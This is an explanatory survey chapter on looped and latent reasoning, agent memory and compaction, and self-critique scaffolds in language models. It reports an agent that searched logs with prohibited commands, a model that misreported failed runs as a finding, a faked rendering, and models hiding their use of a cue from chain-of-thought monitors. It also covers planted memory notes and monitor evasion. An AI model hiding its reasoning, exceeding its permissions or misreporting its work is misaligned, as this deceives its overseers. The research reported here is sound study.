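In October 2026, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang separated the effect of looping from the other changes between model generations by running the same Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. The weights stayed the same and only the depth changed.

The evaluation used eight sets of questions. In five of them, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that the model should take into account. A second AI model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it openly relied on that guess or condition.

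A model may ignore the cue and solve the problem itself, so the score allows for how much the cue helped. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without the cue and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers then depend on the cue. If the monitor detects reliance on the cue in 30% of the correct answers, the score is 30/50, or 60%. The highest possible score is 100%.

The effect was clearest when the researchers told the model not to reveal the cue. The table gives the smaller Ouro model's scores under that instruction.

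| Questions | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five sets, the scores changed little or showed no consistent trend. Neither changes in accuracy nor the length of the chains fully explained the declines. In some examples, the deeper model treated the user's guess as a check on an answer it had reached independently, or did not mention the guess.

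The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is weaker because the models also differed in training data and methods. Still, the two results are compatible. More depth can make some reasoning harder to monitor, and it may not matter whether the depth comes from loops or extra layers. Both results come from small models, and the six- and eight-loop runs went beyond Ouro's default setting, so they are only a rough guide to a model like Astra.

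### Monitoring a chain of thought that has no words

A latent chain of thought seems harder to monitor, since there is nothing to read. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested how much a monitor loses. They gave models a hint that contained the correct answer and counted a model as relying on it only if the hint changed its answer. Because some models made little use of hints at first, they trained all of them to use hints more. They then compared models that answered immediately, models that wrote out their steps, and models that reasoned in vectors with CODI or SIM-CoT.

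Some monitors read the model's text. Others read a rough translation of the network's internal vectors into words. A third kind, called a probe, is a small classifier that takes the vectors themselves as input. Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a case where the model relied on a hint as more suspicious than a case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

On math, written reasoning often exposed the use of the hint. When a model relied on the hint, its final answer contradicted its last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Monitors that read this text scored about 0.92. For CODI, a monitor that saw only the answer scored about 0.81, and one that also read the translated vectors scored about 0.89. Probes scored around 0.9 for every type of model, so the vectors retained the information even without text.

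On common-sense questions, written reasoning revealed less, because a model can usually find plausible support for whatever answer the hint suggests. Translating the vectors also helped little and often produced gibberish. Probes again did best on most of the models but were less reliable on a new set of questions. Their score for SIM-CoT fell from about 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, while their score for written reasoning fell only from about 0.81 to 0.76.

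In these tests, the type of question and the monitor's access to the network mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. This is encouraging for developers, who can train probes on their own models, but of little use to customers and outside researchers, who see only the output. The models were also small, and their training did not reward hiding anything from a probe. Ferreira and colleagues do not settle whether the signal would remain after reinforcement learning, and they cite earlier work in which models learned to evade such monitors.

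## Memory from context, notes and tools

The designs that feed vectors back carry a result from one step to the next. To use a result an hour or a month later, a system has to store it outside the model's fixed weights and return it through the input. Several substitutes for built-in memory do this, and some last much longer than others.

| Memory | What it holds, and where | How it comes back | What gets lost |
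|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text so far, with its keys and values in the KV cache | Attention, at every token | All text beyond the limit |
| Summary | A short version of earlier text, at the start of the context | Attention | Any detail the summary omits |
| Program variables | Exact values and long texts, inside a running program | Code that the model writes | Whatever nobody saves before the program stops |
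| Saved history | The full text of past messages, in a database | A search | Whatever the search misses |
| Note files | Facts and instructions, on a disk | The model opens the file, or software inserts it | Whatever nobody writes down or looks up |

### The context window as working memory

A model can look up a single fact even when its context window is almost full. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled the 200,000-token window of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with invented drug measurements and asked for individual values. With 7,000 facts, which took up 97.5% of the window, the model answered every question correctly. Its accuracy fell from 100% at 7,200 facts to zero at 7,400, because the text no longer fit. GPT-4o, an older model, got nothing right at 3,000 facts.

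Questions that depend on many parts of the text are much harder. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on OOLONG, which requires a model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. GPT-5 scored 44% on lists of 131,000 tokens, less than half its window of 272,000. On a version with questions about pairs of entries, it scored close to zero at only 32,000 tokens. Performance fell as the text grew, and fell faster on tasks that required combining more of it. Window size is therefore a poor measure of how much text a model can use at once.

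### Learning that lasts as long as the examples

If a prompt contains a few examples of an unfamiliar task, a language model can often do the task on a new input. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay the same, and the ability disappears when the examples leave the context.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that attention can imitate gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its errors. The proof uses linear regression, where the task is to find the number *W* for which *y* = *Wx* fits the examples best. One step of gradient descent changes *W* by

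Δ*W* = (η/*N*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *Wx*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is to double the input. Start from *W* = 0 with η = 0.2. The change is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and for a new input of 3 the updated rule predicts 3.

An attention layer can produce the same prediction with fixed weights. Each example's key is its *x*, its value is its *y*, and the query is the new input, 3. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 3 and 6. The proof uses linear attention, which multiplies each value by its score and adds the results, without first rescaling the scores to add up to one. Multiplying the sum by 0.1 gives the prediction, 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.

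The layer also subtracts the new rule's prediction from each example's target, so the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer does the same with these new targets and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A second step of gradient descent would give exactly the same result, and further layers bring the prediction closer to the correct answer of 6.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random regression problems, it learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. They expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers.

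Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that real language models probably work differently. The networks in the experiment trained only on regression problems, while language models learn from ordinary text. The construction also needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the numbers are zero, and LLaMA-7B's matrices have far fewer zeros. Gradient descent on a set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but a language model's answers can change with the order.

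Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. The construction proves that some weights would make a transformer learn this way, and the experiment shows that training can find them if it consists only of such problems. According to *Learning without training* (2025), later research on standard transformers has also mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs. Whatever the mechanism, what the model learns from the examples exists only in the vectors it computes from them, so a system that needs it later has to store the examples or a description of what the model learned.

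### Stores outside the window

In 2023, GPT-4's standard context window held 8,192 tokens, or about 140 short messages. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) worked around this limit by moving information in and out of the context, as an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. When the context is about 70% full, the software sends the model a warning, and the model can then save important facts by calling a function. When the context is full, the software removes older messages and generates a new summary from them and the previous summary. The removed messages remain in a database that the model can search.

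Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about earlier conversations. It answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when it could search the full text.

Windows have since become much larger, but agents also produce much more text. Agents now routinely summarize their context so that they can continue working, which developers call compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that they often do this well before the window is full. A milder method removes only old tool results, such as the contents of a file, and keeps a record that the call took place. Anthropic recommends it for results that the model can fetch again.

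Anthropic introduced this kind of clearing in September 2025 together with a memory tool, which gives the model a directory where it can create, read, change and delete files. The files persist between conversations, and the developer decides where to store them. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, and that adding the memory tool raised the gain to 39%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84%. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which looks for patterns in past sessions and reorganizes the agent's stored memories.

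Recursive Language Models keep even the user's prompt outside the context window. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python program and gives the model little more than the prompt's length and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that searches the text, splits it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The program stores the answers in further variables, so neither the input nor the output has to fit in the context window.

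| Method | Code questions, up to 4.2 million tokens | Research questions, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, with calls on pieces | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

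On the two longest tasks, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context window, since an ordinary coding agent does as well when the prompt is in a file. Calling a model on each piece of the text helps most on the OOLONG tasks, where nearly every entry matters. The comparison puts summaries at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them.

The pieces can also go to models that run programs and make calls of their own. With three levels of these models, GPT-5 scored 76 on the OOLONG pairs. On several tasks, Qwen3-Coder did worse with more levels, partly because it made more coding errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion made performance much worse.

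### Exact loops and variables

A program stores numbers exactly and can repeat a step as many times as needed. Small errors add up when a model tracks the five cups in text, but a few lines of Python can apply a million shuffles correctly. The model only has to write the loop, although a mistake in it affects every step. The proofs that a language model can run any algorithm also rely on software that stores each symbol exactly.

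Running code also lets a model make several tool calls without producing a new response after each one. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* describes programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes one script that makes, for example, five tool calls in a row. The script runs in an isolated environment.

The benefit of code depends on whether the model divides the problem correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long problems whose parts depend on each other. It solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as a recursive model. The score rose from 37% to 93% in chess and from 54% to 87% in logic, but fell from 26% to 6% in mathematics. Hints on how to break the problems down raised the overall score to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32%.

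Some loops also contain a step that code cannot do well. For instance, counting the questions about places in a long list requires interpreting each question. When the model could not call a language model inside the loop, it had to use keyword rules.

### One early fact in a two-million-token job

Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token window works on a software project that generates two million tokens. Near the start, the client says the program should retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. Whenever the window is full, the agent replaces its contents with a summary one sixth as long. That leaves about 33,000 tokens of summary and 167,000 tokens of free space, so the agent writes eleven summaries during the project.

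If every summary shortened all of its material by the same proportion, the first 200,000 tokens would shrink to 33,000 after one summary, 5,600 after two, 930 after three and less than one after seven. The retry limit therefore survives only if the model includes it in each new summary, each time from a window that consists mostly of newer work.

Zahn and Chana tested this kind of instruction by placing 20 unusual requirements, including a retry limit of seven, in a long conversation and summarizing it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the requirements survived the first summary, 62% the second and 46% the third. If each of the other eight summaries in the example kept three quarters of what was left, about 5% would remain after the last one.

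The true figure could be higher, because facts that survive one summary may be more likely to survive the next. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) used the same six-to-one ratio on programming conversations and added about 60,000 tokens of new work after each summary. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 90.1% of questions about the original conversation when it had the full text. This fell to 43.2% after one summary but only to 36.8% after three. User preferences survived best, at 62%, compared with 31.5% for facts about the project, such as the retry limit.

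A much longer run gave a worse result. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) showed an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten facts, such as a rollback deadline, only once and then deleted the file that contained them. The agent then worked through 108 summaries. All ten facts were missing from 106 of them, including the first. The other two came right after a search had accidentally brought the facts back into the context.

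In a second run, software kept the ten facts in a separate store and inserted them after every summary. The agent received all ten facts all 138 times, and each insertion used about 240 tokens. Only 53 of the summaries contained the facts, and the last one contained none, but the agent still reported all ten correctly at the end. The experiment had only one run of each kind, with a small model, but it shows how the retry limit could last through any number of summaries if software copies it as a line of text into every new context.

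Notes are less dependable when the agent has to look them up itself. Saha gave another agent four useful notes, the tools to read them and instructions to use them, but it never opened the note store in 114 turns. In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto's notebook works as memory only because he routinely consults it.

An agent may also find a store that nobody intended as memory. At the end of Saha's first run, the agent without a store still listed all ten facts correctly because it had searched its own session logs, using commands that its instructions prohibited. A claim that an agent has no memory therefore has to cover its logs as well as its official notes.

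### Missing, wrong and planted memories

Better summaries can reduce the losses but not eliminate them. *KVMem* (2026) explains that because a summary is shorter than the original, two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between the histories, no model can answer correctly in both cases from the summary alone. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. After enough tosses, a summary of fixed length has to omit some results, though the agent can still look them up if the full history is on disk.

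It is also hard to know in advance which details will matter. In *MemSIF* (2026), a model answered 56% of questions correctly from the original evidence, but only 31% to 40% from summaries that a model had written before anyone asked the questions.

The loss is easier to notice when someone asks for the missing information directly. When Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts into one short summary and asked for individual values, the model answered 40% correctly and said it did not know the rest. But when requirements disappeared, nobody asked about them, and the model confidently produced work that violated them. The agent with the retry limit would probably write three retries, the usual choice, because nothing would prompt it to check.

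Summaries can also preserve mistakes. Saha's second agent had a job with 16 phases and 64 files. The store held only the ten facts, so the agent depended on the summaries for information about the job. It skipped two phases and later reported that it was in phase 52, working on files 203 to 206. The summaries repeated this error from one context to the next. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also found that agents chose worse next actions after a summary, possibly because they misjudged their progress. The experiments could not fully separate this explanation from missing information.

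An accurate note can become outdated, so Saha's software adds a warning if the file it describes has changed since the agent wrote the note. Someone can also plant a false note. Saha cites research showing that such a note can remain unused until a later event brings it into the context, and that simple filters do not reliably stop this.

Several defenses check memories before an agent relies on them. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces each entry in a summary to its source and removes the model's own unsupported reasoning. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), the agent keeps a file of advice on repairing programs, and a new version replaces the old one only if it passes a comparison on separate test problems. *CompactionRL* (2026) instead trains the model to write summaries that help it finish the task. None of these methods can restore a detail that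 the system has deleted everywhere.

### Remembering facts and acquiring skills

An agent that stores the answer to a problem can solve that problem again. There is much weaker evidence from 2026 that notes can help an agent acquire a skill, which means getting better at problems it has not seen.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested agents with frozen weights on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Each agent tried every task four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, some agents also wrote a short rule for later use, such as what to do in a certain situation.

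A Mistral Large agent with notes solved 1.6 times as many tasks as one without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as many when it also received the correct actions after a failure. With the correct actions, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without notes never solved. Mistral Large also improved when it read notes from Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet improved, by less, with notes from Mistral.

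These are large gains for a model whose weights never changed, but the agents were repeating the same tasks. In the first round, when every task was new, the agents with notes did no better than those without, even though they were already saving lessons from other tasks. This suggests that most of the benefit came from remembering what to do in a particular task.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) directly separated the two kinds of learning. Its agents solved puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one colored grid into another. Over 200 rounds, the same 25 rules kept returning with new grids, so agents could reuse a rule but not an old answer. The agents then took two tests, one with new grids for the same 25 rules and one with 100 unfamiliar rules. They lost points for wrong answers and for requesting examples. The table shows how much each system reduced these losses compared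 with the same system without memory or extra training.

| System | Familiar rules | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with notes | Nothing measurable | Nothing measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash with notes | 25% | Nothing measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash with notes and expert guidance | 74% | Nothing measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B with GLM's notes, both with guidance | 34% | Nothing measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B with trained weights | 57% | 29% |

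The guidance was for the agent to write a Python program for each rule, test it on the examples, and save it for reuse. Without such advice, the agents remembered less than a simple program that stored every example and showed it again. Sometimes an agent had saved the right note but was not shown it. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle type, but the software showed it only six notes at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known. GLM saw the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 occasions.

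The puzzles all combine the same 160 basic operations, so good notes could have helped with unfamiliar rules, but only changing the weights did. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate GLM's responses in situations that Qwen had met. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the software, which untrained Qwen used so badly that it solved more puzzles without it. But the trained model solved about half of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with about a third at best for untrained Qwen. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may learn more general lessons from their notes.

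Training can also store facts. Dennis and colleagues turned each programming conversation into thousands of practice questions and answers and used them to adjust Qwen's weights. They propose doing this every night. Afterwards, the model answered 80.4% of the questions with no notes or history in its context, compared with 36.8% after three summaries. The architecture was the same in both cases. A company can choose to keep a model's weights fixed or to retrain it every night.

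## Self-monitoring added by a scaffold

According to Minsky, self-monitoring needs a record of recent activity and a process that reads the record and acts on it. A language model's output can serve as the record, and a scaffold can supply the process by sending that output back for review. Such reviews have sometimes made answers much better and sometimes worse, depending mostly on how well the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones.

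### The basic loop

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A checker examines the answer and returns a verdict, usually with criticism.
3. The scaffold adds the criticism to the model's input, next to the task and the earlier answer.
4. The model writes a new answer.
5. The scaffold repeats steps 2 to 4 until the checker finds nothing more to fix or the rounds run out.

Suppose the task is to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N*, and the first version adds them one at a time. The checker points out that this is slow and that the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 gives the same result. The second version uses the formula, and the criticism has this effect only because it is now part of the text.

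The checker can be the same model with a different prompt. This is easy to set up, but the model may miss an error because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. A different model may catch some of these errors, though models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same ones. An outside test, such as a compiler or a proof checker, doesn't rely on a model's judgment, but it checks only certain properties. For example, a compiler can accept a program that computes the wrong result.

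### Two designs from 2023

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, criticized it and revised it, up to four times, with all earlier drafts and criticism in the prompt. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. In a dialogue task, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred its own revised replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time.

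Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4's accuracy rising only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's not changing. For 94% of the math answers, ChatGPT gave feedback that everything looked good. When an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong, accuracy rose by more than five percentage points, so they could often fix a mistake once they were told there was one.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call produces a short reflection on what went wrong. The scaffold adds the last one to three reflections to the prompt for the next attempt.

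One test consisted of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. The agent noted the lamp's location in its reflection, and its second attempt succeeded. A simple hand-written rule was enough to trigger these reflections. It stopped any attempt that kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven.

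For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran its program against them. GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The results differed because the tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed all of them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding only tests left the rate at 60%, while adding both tests and written reflections raised it to 68%. Adding only reflections lowered it to 52%, because without tests the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and went on to damage it.

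### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Seven months after Reflexion, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that much of the reported progress came from flaws in the experiments. In several experiments, the scaffold used the answer key to decide when to stop. Such a loop never changes a right answer, so accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the answer key, and the table shows the percentage accuracy.

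| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per set, so a four-point drop is eight questions. But no model improved on either set, and GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 did no better with three different wordings of the request for criticism. The request itself probably caused GPT-3.5's sharp drop on common-sense questions. The wrong options were often plausible, and asking the model to look for problems pushed it toward one of them.

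Another flaw was comparing methods that used different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticize each other's answers before settling on one. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on grade-school math. Taking the most common answer among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Weak first prompts also made revision look better than it was. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using up to 30 given concepts, but it was told to include them all only at the criticism step. When Huang and colleagues put that instruction into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, compared with the 67.0 that Self-Refine had reported after revision. Revising the new draft lowered its score to 75.1.

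### What a checker adds

A simple calculation explains how the same loop can help in one case and hurt in another. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and the checker accepts 54 of them. It also accepts 8 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 62 accepted answers, 54 are right, which is 87%. In general,

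accuracy among accepted answers = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the solver's accuracy, and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the checker accepts.

The same checker is much less useful on hard problems. If the solver is right only 10% of the time, the checker accepts 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong.

For revision to help, the new answers must also be right more often than the rejected ones were. In the first example, only 6 of the 38 rejected answers were right, so almost any rewriting would raise accuracy. But if the solver starts at 95%, the checker rejects 9.5 right answers and 4 wrong ones per hundred, so about 70% of the rejected answers were right. A model that gets 60% of its rewrites right would then lower its accuracy from 95% to 93.6%. Something like this may have happened to GPT-4 on grade-school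 math.

Everything so far assumes that the checker accepts 20% of the solver's wrong answers, whatever caused them. But if both misread a question in the same way, the checker will treat the wrong answer as right. Suppose it accepts 90% of wrong answers caused by such shared errors, and still 20% of the others. The table shows the accuracy among accepted answers, starting from the same 60% solver. In the last column, an answer has to pass five separate checks, which make their mistakes independently apart from the shared errors.

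| Share of wrong answers due to shared errors | One check | Five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | nearly 100% |
| A quarter | 78% | 86% |
| Half | 71% | 75% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

Like majority voting, repeating the check removes only random mistakes. If half of the errors are shared, accuracy cannot rise above 75%, however many times the check is repeated. Repetition also rejects more right answers, and only 59% of them pass five checks in a row. The relevant error rates are therefore the checker's rates on the solver it will check, since its rates on other systems' answers can be misleading.

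### Training models to correct themselves

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also found that a Gemini model became less accurate on competition mathematics after reviewing its work. It got 52.6% of the problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% after the review, because it changed 4.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

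Showing the model examples of successful corrections hardly helped. The model mostly learned to leave its answers alone, which avoids making correct answers wrong but fixes few mistakes. It also got better at fixing a stored set of older answers while getting worse at fixing its own new ones.

Kumar and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. Without this constraint, the model could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. On the mathematics problems, reviewing an answer had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before this training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. The answer key was needed only during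 training.

Some of this ability seems to exist without special training. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the chains of thought of several open models. The models often recovered within the same response, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by continuing with the right value without mentioning it. Even models with no training in long reasoning did this, which suggests that the rechecking in reasoning models such as R1 strengthens an existing behavior. But a planted error is probably easier to catch than a real one, because it doesn't come from the model's own misunderstanding.

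### Olympiad proofs

By 2025, a scaffold could make much better use of a model's ability to check. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. With a different prompt, the same model checks the proof line by line and writes a bug report. The prompt tells it not to fix anything and to separate critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification. An optional step removes false alarms from the report. The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats until the proof passes five checks in a row or the scaffold ends the attempt.

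With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this pipeline solved five of the six problems. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its best one, the scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%.

Some of the improvement came from extra working time. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and nearly always ran out on the first attempt, so the second step let it continue. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this extra time from the effect of checking. Huang and Yang did not measure the checker's error rates, though in their experience it seldom missed a critical error, and another run usually caught any that it did miss. The solver and checker seem to have shared few serious errors, even though they were the same model.

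Developers have since trained this behavior into models. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes a proof and then grades it. Training rewarded both the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the grade, so the model earned more reward for identifying a gap in its proof than for grading the flawed proof as complete.

Formal proof checkers don't rely on a model's judgment. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. A proof that passes is correct, whatever errors the model tends to make. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that statement matches the original question.

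### Limits found in 2026

Most work can't be verified by a proof checker, so a model that reviews it has to judge its quality. A model can be biased when it judges its own work, and using a more capable model may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and sometimes more so. In a review loop, this bias has the same effect as a shared error, which is that the checker approves work that needs revision.

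Using more capable models may not reduce their bias toward their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more biased.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such an error in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer that read only the write-up would have found data to support the claim. It would have had to look at the runs to catch the mistake.

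A similar problem affects AI judges on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* mentions a rendering faked by GPT-5.5, which a judge could detect only by inspecting the 3D model's geometry. The benchmark uses human judges, but its scaffold now includes a second agent that criticizes each result like a demanding client before the first agent revises it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. The models and the scaffold both changed, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the critic.

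Criticism is also unreliable as a safety measure in teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, since catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

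Programs written by teams of agents missed more patients than programs written by one agent. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

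Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve every piece of work. They tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed the work, and repeated all three with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not consistently elsewhere.

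Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that the gap arose because teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less on the recommender task. Another Claude model identified the behaviors from the transcripts, so this explanation also relies on a model as a checker.

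The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The experiments used only Claude models, but they suggest that a reviewer's scope and authority matter at least as much as having a reviewer at all.

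### What the checker cannot see

A scaffold handles a network's inputs and outputs, such as prompts, generated text, tool calls, files and test results. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams could read messages and the files in a shared folder, but not each other's reasoning or chat histories. If a programmer agent noticed a danger and wrote nothing about it, a reviewer agent could discover it only by testing the program.

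The checker also has no access to the network's activations, the vectors its layers compute, so it would have missed the intermediate results in the filler experiments by Brauer and colleagues, however capable it was.

When a model reviews its own answer in the same context, attention can still reach the keys and values cached while the model was writing. If the scaffold starts a new session, the model has only the text and computes new keys and values from it. The new session loses information about how the model produced the answer, but it may also be less likely to repeat the original mistake, especially if the scaffold passes on the finished answer without the reasoning that led to it.

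A developer with access to the vectors can have the scaffold use them too. For example, the scaffold could run a probe at every step, like those tested by Ferreira and colleagues, and stop the model when the probe's score gets too high.

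## Self-monitoring learned inside the network

Developers have to add a probe that reads a network's vectors. Training might also produce a monitor that nobody designed, because higher layers can use the results of lower ones, and the network can use what it cached at earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of such a monitor, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, and it can imitate those descriptions. Researchers therefore change a model's vectors directly and check whether its statements about itself change to match.

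### Asking a model about an inserted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) extracted a vector for a concept such as bread by taking a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its activations, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about.

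A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread could have inferred the concept from its own text. With 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey inserted nothing, the model never reported a thought in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

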